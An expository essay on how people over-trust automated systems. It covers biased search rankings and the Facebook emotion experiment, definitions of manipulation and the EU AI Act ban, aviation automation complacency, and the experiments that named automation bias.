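Travellers had meanwhile begun to search for themselves instead of through an agent, but a program still chose which result came first. Consumer Reports (2013) recalls that its research, beginning in 2000, had found "disturbing evidence of bias" in how travel websites presented fares. Search engines also sold services that competed with the sites they listed. *Design of Search Engine Services* (Edelman and Lai, 2016) compared people who had made similar Google searches but received different results. When Google gave its own Flight Search a prominent place, clicks on paid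 advertisements rose by more than half, and clicks on unpaid results fell by about the same amount. This is stronger evidence than the airline figures because the layout changed while the searches were similar. However, it covers only clicks, and clicking commits a person to much less than taking a flight or voting.

### Experiments with biased search rankings

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on whether a ranking can change political preferences. The five experiments had a total of 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Epstein and Robertson kept the items the same and changed only their order, which the airline investigators could not do. They did not, however, present the experiments as a test of Moor's argument.

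Each of the first three experiments had 102 participants, recruited in San Diego, who were asked about the 2010 Australian election because they were expected to know little about it. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine with 30 real web pages on five pages of results. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixed order. Afterwards, all participants gave their preferences again.

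Epstein and Robertson measured the effect as the percentage increase in supporters of the favoured candidate:

*shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before*

The first experiment found a shift of 48%. If 50 people out of 100 supported the candidate beforehand and 74 did afterwards, for example, the shift would be 24 ÷ 50, or 48%. The net change in this example is 24 people in 100, but the 48% is easily misread as the share of participants whose minds the ranking changed.

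About a quarter of the people who saw a biased ranking in the first experiment showed signs of noticing the bias. The researchers then disguised it by putting a page that favoured the other candidate near the top. With that page in fourth place, fewer people noticed, and the shift towards the favoured candidate was 63%. With it in third place, nobody seemed to notice, and the shift was still 37%. An online experiment with 2,100 Americans also produced a shift of 37%, and fewer than one in ten noticed the bias. Those who noticed moved even further towards the favoured candidate than the others, perhaps because they took the ranking as a sign that the candidate was better.

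The reported share of people who noticed the bias may be too low. Asking directly about bias would have suggested the answer, so Epstein and Robertson asked whether anything about the results had bothered people and looked for comments about bias. Someone could have noticed the slant but not been bothered by it, or not written it down.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers addressed the objection that Americans have no reason to care about an Australian election. They tested 2,150 undecided Indian voters on the actual candidates during India's 2014 general election. The shift was much smaller, about 10%, although hardly anyone noticed the bias. One would expect a smaller shift among people who had been hearing about the candidates for months.

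### Replications and warnings

In 2017 Epstein and Robertson, with David Lazer and Christo Wilson, repeated the online experiment as part of a larger study with 3,600 people from 39 countries. The shift was 39%, almost the same as before. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. People who saw the warnings spent more time on lower results. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect entirely.

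These results suggest that disclosure alone is not enough. A warning tells people that the list is slanted, but they still have to find and read the lower-ranked pages, and most have limited time. Changing the order spares them that effort. The 1984 airline rules addressed the order itself, while the 2016 rule relied on disclosure.

An independent group got a different result. In a preregistered 2021 study, Tim Draws and colleagues gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a set of search results that was balanced overall, and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they had examined.

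The two sets of findings may be compatible. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, a person who opened only the top few pages read mostly one side's case. If people were persuaded by the content of those pages, the order mattered because it determined what they read, and they need not have had any special trust in the search engine. Biased rankings would then be a different problem from computer authority. But the topics, participants and length of the search also differed between the studies, so this explanation needs a direct test.

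### Do rankings change real elections?

Epstein has made much larger claims. In 2019 he told a US Senate subcommittee that biased search results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election. He reached this figure by collecting search results from 95 people's computers, judging that the results favoured Clinton, and applying the effect size from his experiments. Google denied altering its results to favour a candidate.

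The calculation does not support the claim. Nobody observed a vote changing. The experiments gave undecided people one source of information and measured their preferences within minutes. Voters in 2016 had seen both candidates on television for more than a year, and many had made up their minds. Search results can also favour one candidate without anyone arranging it, for example because more of the popular news sites favour that candidate. The experiments show that a search engine could influence undecided voters if it ranked pages for that purpose, which is worrying, but they do not show that any search engine has done so.

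Robertson later studied ordinary search use. In 2023 he and colleagues reported on Americans who had let them record their searches and browsing around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The news participants opened was more partisan than the news Google's results had shown them. In this case people's own preferences contributed more to one-sided reading than the ranking did, though the study could not rule out small effects of ranking on people who had no strong preference.

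### Answers in place of lists

Search engines now often put a written answer above the list of links, and the reader may never reach the list. Epstein and colleagues tested such answers in 2022 on 1,736 Americans, again using the Australian election. Biased answer boxes shifted preferences by up to 39%, and people who saw an answer box searched for less time and clicked on fewer results. When a simulated voice assistant gave biased replies to several questions, the shift was over 65%. The researchers wrote the answers themselves, so the experiments show how much slanted answers can shift preferences, but not how slanted AI-written answers usually are.

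The Pew Research Center measured how often people look beyond such answers by analysing the searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a source in the summary itself in only 1%. Google shows summaries more often for some questions than for others, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a reader who opens no sources cannot know what the summary left out, much like the passenger on the telephone with a travel agent. Writing assistants that suggest slanted text raise a related problem, but their users then put the slant into their own words.

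### Facebook's emotion experiment

The volunteers in the search experiments knew they were in a study, but for one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University published the results in 2014. They wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read one another's posts.

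A program classified posts as positive or negative by whether they contained certain words. It withheld a share of friends' positive posts from some users' news feeds and a share of friends' negative posts from others'. For control groups, it withheld a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but only by about one word in a thousand. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. They were detectable only because the sample was enormous, and no individual user would have noticed one. The researchers argued that tiny effects matter when a company has hundreds of millions of users. Small effects do add up across that many people, but the researchers only counted words, and a person may write less cheerfully to fit in with gloomy friends without feeling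 any worse.

The public objected mainly to the secrecy, and that objection does not depend on the size of the effect. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern that the study might not have followed the usual principles of obtaining consent and allowing people to opt out. The experiment made one hidden choice public, but Facebook's ordinary feed also selected posts by a formula that users could not see.

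### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Many people called the Facebook experiment manipulation, and philosophers disagree about whether the secrecy made it so. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and so takes over part of the decision. In their view, a person who understands how they are being influenced can take it into account, and the influence becomes something else, such as persuasion or coercion.

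A guilt trip seems to be a counterexample to the hidden-influence account. A mother tells her adult son that he should go on holiday and not worry about her sitting alone at Christmas. He knows exactly what she is doing and tells her so, but he still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Most people would say that she manipulated him. A defender could reply that he does not fully grasp how the guilt is working on him, but that reply makes the account hard to refute, since nobody fully grasps their own motives.

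Michael Klenk proposed in 2022 that manipulation is careless and only sometimes hidden. On his account, a manipulator wants a particular result and does not care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons for it. This covers both the mother and a search engine that ranks pages only to keep people clicking. But it seems to cover too much. A soft-drink advertisement with a catchy tune gives no reason to buy the drink and is not meant to. Yet someone who hums along, knows it is an advertisement and buys a bottle has hardly been manipulated.

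In practice, the disagreement affects whether a search engine still counts as manipulating people after it warns them. Biased rankings shifted preferences by 14% even with the detailed warning. If manipulation has to be hidden, that shift doesn't count as manipulation. Otherwise, the warning may only have made the manipulation less effective. Researchers can study manipulation that people don't notice whichever side is right.

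### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

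The Act comes closer to Klenk on secrecy, because its preamble covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. Under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

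The requirement of significant harm leaves out many cases, probably including a list that sells someone a slightly worse flight. A search engine that secretly steered voters might meet it, but a regulator would have to show that the ranking changed their decisions, which has been difficult even to estimate. The 30-minute penalty might not even count as AI under the Act, whose definition is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. Since 1989, the EU has had a separate code for airline reservation systems that requires neutral displays. A regulator can enforce it by examining the order of the flights, without having to prove what any traveller noticed.

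## Why people stop checking reliable machines

Travel agents could not see the formula that ranked the flights on their screens, but airline pilots usually had the facts they needed on the instrument panel. Some crashed because nobody in the cockpit checked it. These crashes led accident investigators and aviation psychologists to take up the problem of excessive trust, and they drew little on the critics of computers. They called the problem complacency long before anyone had measured it.

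### Two accidents

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the landing gear is safely down failed to come on. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, recount what followed. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, and it flew on autopilot while the crew looked into the problem. The captain and first officer took out the bulb to check it and had trouble putting the fitting back together. Meanwhile, the autopilot stopped holding altitude, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude alert chimed in the cockpit, and a radar controller who saw the altitude on his screen asked an ambiguous question, but the crew never noticed the descent. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 people.

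The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight and found that a problem with a landing-gear light had distracted them. The crew probably felt free to work on the bulb because the autopilot was flying, but the accident cannot show how much they trusted it. They might also have neglected the altitude if one of them had been flying by hand.

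The board cited reliance on automation in its official finding on a later accident. On 28 February 1984 Scandinavian Airlines Flight 901, a DC-10, landed much too fast at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. It touched down more than halfway along the runway, ran off the end and stopped in a tidal inlet. Everyone survived. The aircraft's autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a speed the pilots select, had left the speed far too high. The board found that the probable cause was that the crew had disregarded the procedures for monitoring airspeed, continued the landing when they should have broken it off, and relied too much on an autothrottle with a history of recent malfunctions.

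This accident is better evidence of excessive reliance than Eastern 401, because the crew had no broken light to distract them and the instruments showed the speed. But the crew had reason to check the autothrottle because of its record, so the accident doesn't illustrate the gradual relaxation that a long run of good performance is supposed to produce. The investigators also had to infer the crew's trust from what the crew failed to do.

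### "Complacency" in incident reports

By 1976 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and controllers, had a category for complacency. Its coding manual defined the term as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance" because of an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state (quoted in Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992).

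An analyst who used this label had to read a state of mind into an account written after the event. The reports also covered only flights on which something had gone wrong, so nobody could tell how often equally relaxed crews landed without trouble. In 1981 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener asked in the title of a conference paper whether the term was useful for air safety.

A year earlier, he and Renwick Curry had argued that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a task on the flight deck but whether they should. Eastern 401 was their example of a failure to monitor, but several of their other cases have little to do with inattention. One involved a device that *feathers* the propeller of a failed engine, turning the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to keep pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. Shortly after a take-off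 from Los Angeles, a broken hose made the device feather the right propeller, although that engine was working. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

Crews sometimes trusted warning systems too much and sometimes too little. A false stall warning at Denver led a crew to abandon a take-off at about 150 knots, although their airspeed and pitch readings were normal, and the aircraft overran the runway. Another captain continued an approach through three ground-proximity alarms and crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast. Pilots often complained about false alarms from the ground-proximity system, yet Wiener and Curry credited it with dramatically reducing the number of aircraft that crews flew into the ground. Teaching pilots to distrust automation in general would have lost that benefit.

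Wiener and Curry's most direct evidence of complacency was a letter from an airline's training manager. He had noticed "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers who returned to the older Boeing 707 after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled part of their training. This is one manager's impression, and a first officer who looks passive in an unfamiliar cockpit may only be out of practice. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to lost flying skill, but they found that many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to keep their skills up.

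### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why even conscientious operators would have difficulty supervising automatic systems. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She described designers who think operators are unreliable and so automate as much of the job as they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Automation prepares them badly for both.

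Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process's output smoothly, with few actions. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too far, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

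Bainbridge cited research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

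Bainbridge thought the worst problem was that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, and then ask a person to check them. The operator can't follow the calculation as it happens. He can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the judgment the company had considered inadequate for the job. Norbert Wiener had made a similar point about speed in 1960, but that doesn't show Bainbridge took it from him.

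One of her remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely experience failures. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to remedies such as training and written procedures, which they think can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

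Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and later evidence suggests that she described a risk rather than a certainty. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues reported in 2010 that more automation did not always make people respond worse to failures. The conventional view, which Wickens describes in the history of the field by Hancock and colleagues, is that more automation improves routine work but worsens these responses. He suggests that clear displays can protect people, as can training them to expect the unexpected.

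### The experiment with three tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulation. The 1992 report describes the main procedure in detail, for 24 adults who had three tasks on one screen:

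- *Tracking.* They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window.
- *Fuel management.* They switched pumps on and off to keep two tanks at a set level. Now and then a pump stopped working for a minute.
- *System monitoring.* They watched four gauges whose pointers normally wandered around the middle of the scale. A pointer that shifted away from the middle meant a fault.

People did the first two tasks by hand, while an automatic routine handled the third. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

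In one group, the routine always caught 14 of the 16 faults for half the people and always caught 9 for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected people with a routine of constant reliability to make up their minds about it early and stop reconsidering.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every ten-minute block after that, the group whose routine varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults the routine missed. Later reviews usually give the averages as 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. Both groups had detected faults well when they worked by hand, so ability does not explain the difference. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off to imitate a complete failure. The constant group then detected more faults than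 before, but still fewer than the variable group.

The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose routine missed seven faults in ten minutes were no better at catching them than people whose routine missed two. This is some evidence against the idea that people stop checking because a machine works well, since a routine that misses nearly half the faults works badly. It suggests instead that predictable performance made people inattentive. However, the subgroups were small, and in 2007 Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people monitored worse as reliability rose above the levels tested here.

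The researchers told everyone that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also that they should focus on the other two tasks. Participants therefore neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. This cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both received the same instructions.

Cockpit experience does not seem to be a reliable protection either. Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a study by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout its failure.

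### Why the effect needs competing tasks

In the second 1993 experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They were very efficient at detecting faults the routine missed, whether or not its reliability was constant. A 1989 experiment in simulated air traffic control had a similar result. People whose only task was to watch the display noticed conflicts between aircraft about as well when a computer aid failed to report them as when they had no aid.

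The likely reason is that a person with nothing else to do loses nothing by watching the gauges, even if they trust the routine completely. When they also have a target to track and tanks to fill, each glance at the gauges takes attention away from work that visibly needs doing. They can't watch everything, so they cut back most on checking the task that already seems to be taken care of. On Eastern 401, the competing task was the landing-gear light.

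This differs from the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described in people who have a single dull thing to watch. The second experiment does not refute her claim, because its faults came at least every few minutes. A person whose only task is to watch might still miss a failure that happens once a year.

A program with nothing like self-satisfaction can show the same effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, published in 2000, describes a simulated network of simple connected units that became worse at monitoring under automation. As with people, the decline depended on how much the automation's reliability varied and how complex the task was. A remedy close to Bainbridge's is adaptive automation, in which tasks pass back and forth between the person and the machine. Hancock and colleagues report that it has reduced complacency in experiments.

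### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people divide their attention among instruments, objected around 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides their glances perfectly will miss some faults. To prove complacency, a researcher must show that the person checked less often than was ideal. In this sense, *automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. Moray called the opposite mistake, checking too often, scepticism.

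The faults in the 1992 report lasted ten seconds, so it is easy to work out how often someone should ideally look in a simplified version of the task. Suppose that one glance is enough to spot a fault. Someone who looks every 10 seconds catches every fault, and someone who looks every 20 seconds catches half. Suppose also that they lose one point for each glance, because it interrupts the tracking, and 20 points for each missed fault. The table gives the expected number of points lost over ten minutes when the routine leaves two or seven faults uncorrected.

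| How often the person looks | Glances | Cost with 2 faults | Cost with 7 faults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every 10 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Every 20 seconds | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Never | 0 | 40 | 140 |

With two faults, the best policy is never to look, so a person who follows it misses both faults without being complacent. With seven faults, the best policy is to look every 10 seconds. Someone who looks every 20 seconds will catch half the faults in either case, even though that is too often with two faults and not often enough with seven. The detection rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a person is checking too much or too little.

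How often people should check also depends on the penalty for missing a fault. If the penalty is more than 30 points, looking every 10 seconds is best in both cases. If it is less than about 9, nobody should look. The constant and variable groups faced the same number of uncorrected faults on average, so at either extreme both should have checked equally often. The constant group may have been complacent, or the variable group may have been too suspicious. The researchers never told people the penalty for a missed fault, so we can't tell which from the detection rates.

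Another result, though, supports complacency as the explanation. People in the variable group did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so any extra checking they did seems to have interfered little with those tasks. If so, the constant group should have checked more often.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) extended Moray's approach by modeling the best checking strategy for this kind of simulation. In the model, that strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, as in the example above when missed faults have serious consequences. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but became more efficient with time. Growing complacency should have moved them further from the best strategy, so the result counts against complacency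 as the explanation.

### Where people looked

Moray's objection made eye-tracking important, because eye-tracking lets researchers count glances instead of inferring them from missed faults. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported on air traffic controllers who used an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to report a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. The finding links missed failures to reduced checking, but it does not establish how much checking would have been ideal.

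Some failures happen even when people look at the displays. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator and published the results in 2007. The pilots watched basic readings such as airspeed much more than the displays that showed what the automation was set to do. They often missed automatic changes of setting, and sometimes they looked at the right display but didn't understand what it meant for the flight. A researcher who only counted glances would conclude that those pilots had checked, which is one reason Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later proposed an account of complacency based on attention rather than on eye movements alone.

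People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out actions on a user's behalf, face a similar choice about when to check. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

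Together, the results suggest that many people stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble, although the first result alone looks like complacency. Watching for trouble may be a better use of their time if the agent is usually right and they can undo its mistakes. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, about its own product, and people who kept using the agent may have differed from those who gave it up. Anthropic also did not measure how many mistakes users overlooked, so Moray's question remains unanswered for these users.

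A sensible level of checking can also become too low without the person knowing. Tan et al. discuss automation whose reliability drops silently, so operators must infer the change from a few errors, some of them due to chance, while they keep working. In the example above, someone who had rightly stopped looking at the gauges when the routine left two faults uncorrected would get no signal when the number rose to seven, because the green light would stay on.

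## The experiments that named and measured automation bias

The complacency experiments counted how often people missed a fault that an automatic routine had also missed. A computer can also recommend the wrong action, and a person may then carry it out even though the instruments show that it is wrong. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California came across this problem around 1990 while testing electronic versions of the pilot's checklist.

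### The engine fire

A paper checklist only lists the steps, so the crew have to look at the aircraft to see whether a step has been completed. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared a paper checklist with two electronic versions in a flight simulator. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked items complete automatically. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs.

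A year later, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) analysed an engine shutdown in what seems to be the same simulation. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist advised crews to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. Of the crews using that checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper one.

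These percentages probably describe very few crews. If the researchers divided the twelve equally among the three checklists, 75% is three crews and 25% is one. If the checklist made no difference and four of these eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the automated group about a quarter of the time. The result justified a larger experiment but was weak evidence by itself.

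The researchers also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who performed the steps from memory. They suggested that working from memory, like using the computer, discourages people from gathering information. In both cases the crew already have an answer, so they have less reason to look at the engine.

### A route between two storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots a computer for changing a flight's route in the air. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

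The researchers chose the third of their four cases because the computer's advice was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the program treated the weather forecast as certain. It proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and a pilot could be expected to know that these two might merge.

Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the computer's proposal chose the bad eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who only sketched. That last pilot found the route without help, by deciding on one waypoint at a time and never comparing east with west. The results suggest that the computer's proposal had an effect, but four against one is weak evidence with groups of ten.

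The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments are more informative than the counts. Nine of the ten who received the automatic proposal also worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several plotted a western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues concluded that "blindly accepting" the computer's advice could not be the whole explanation.

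Taking the suggestions away would not have made the pilots better planners overall. In the second case, a northern detour had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north. Four of the ten who only sketched went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers never looked at the winds.

### A definition with two kinds of error

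Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, named *automation bias* in a 1996 book chapter. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract from the same year, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) define it as errors people make when they rely on automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Researchers in other fields have kept the definition, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of advice from hiring software, gives a full version of it.

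Mosier and Skitka divided the errors into two kinds. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the decision aid did not report it. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite available evidence against it. A driver makes an omission error by missing the sign for a closed bridge because the route planner gave no warning, and a commission error by driving past the sign because the planner recommends the bridge. The people in the complacency experiments who overlooked the gauges had made omission errors, although the term was not yet in use.

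The definition combines an error with its cause. An experimenter can count errors, but has to infer that the person used the computer's cue as a shortcut. The pilots who plotted a western route but still chose the eastern one wrongly followed the computer, even though they had looked for information. Jovchevski and colleagues account for such cases by distinguishing *weak* automation bias, in which people follow the computer without consulting evidence that contradicts it, from *strong* automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the computer anyway. Most experiments cannot distinguish the two because they record only what people did in the end.

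On either version, the person must have been able to discover that the computer was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues use this condition to exclude a case that others have called automation bias. During the Gaza war, Israeli military analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds approving some of the targets listed by a program called Lavender. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the wrongful deaths came from misuse of the system, not automation bias. Norbert Wiener's two complaints differed in much the same way, as one was about machines too fast to check and the other about people too lazy to check them.

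### Eighty students and 100 events

People miss things without computers too, so a count of omission errors does not show that a decision aid caused them. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick therefore compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, describes the experiment in detail.

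Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Throughout each flight, they had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. If three gauges went into the red together, they had to press a reset button instead. The eight flights contained 100 of these events in total, one every 40 seconds on average.

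Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right. The other half had only the gauges and the map. The aid worked properly on 88 events, did not announce six, and gave a wrong directive on the remaining six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The researchers counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button, so a miss meant the student had not responded at all.

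Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, even though the correct information was on the same screen each time. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

They still did better overall. Skitka gives the averages for all 100 events and for the 88 ordinary ones, and the other figures in the table come from the error counts or from subtraction.

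| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gave the right directive | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If they behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it failed on roughly one event in five, though they might well become more careful before then. This comparison also counts every event equally, which is reasonable for a laboratory task but not for aircraft, where shutting down a good engine matters far more than reporting a position late.

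In the abstract of their 1999 article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without an aid "out-performed" those with one. That is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but not of the 100 events as a whole. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily conclude that the students would have been better off without the aid.

### Problems with the figures

At one point in the NASA report, Skitka writes that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the unannounced events, but they missed 2.44 of the six on average, which makes them about 59% accurate. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published article, says that students missed 41% of unannounced events and followed wrong prompts 65% of the time. The report's 65% is probably the rate of following wrong prompts, given by mistake as the accuracy rate.

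The other conflict affects how to interpret the results. Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table of correlations shows fewer errors among students who estimated that the aid failed more often. The table is more believable, because students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds.

The statistical test for omission errors also seems to cover only 64 of the 80 students, judging by the degrees of freedom, while the tests of overall performance cover 79. The report does not explain the difference. The missing students are unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between 41% and 3%, but the exact percentages are less certain.

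### Were the students being unreasonable?

A student who ignored the gauges and always obeyed the aid would have got 88 events right, more than the unaided students averaged. Neville Moray's objection to the complacency experiments therefore applies here too. People who want a decent score with little effort may be right to rely on a good aid.

Moray's objection is weaker here, however, because the students who relied on the aid do not seem to have gained anything else from it. Even if not checking the gauges saved them attention, they were no better than the other group at tracking the moving target, the task that needed the most attention. They also found the experiment just as difficult and said they had tried just as hard.

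Most of the students also did not think the aid was infallible. They guessed, on average, that it gave notice of 81% of events, when it actually gave notice of 94%, and they had a similar opinion of its directives. Someone who believes that nearly one directive in five is wrong seems to have a good reason to look at the gauge before pressing the button.

The omission result has a proper comparison, so it is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful. The commission result lacks a comparison group whose human assistant called out events and was sometimes wrong, so students might have obeyed a person just as readily.

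Skitka found similar rates in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives.

### Professional pilots and an engine that was not on fire

The students in the psychology laboratory had little at stake, and none had flown an airliner. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Mark Burdick published a study of professional pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

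During the flight, the system that alerts crews to engine trouble gave a false fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response.

The pilots themselves did not think the shutdown was the safer choice, though one could defend it as safer than risking an engine fire. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. Their answers showed that they knew the right procedure, although they had not followed it in flight.

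Some pilots also remembered evidence that had not existed. When they described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see with the event. A pilot might sincerely report having confirmed the fire on other instruments when those instruments had shown nothing wrong. This is a problem for studying automation through incident reports, as NASA had done since the 1970s, because a commission error may look like a properly checked decision in the pilot's own account.

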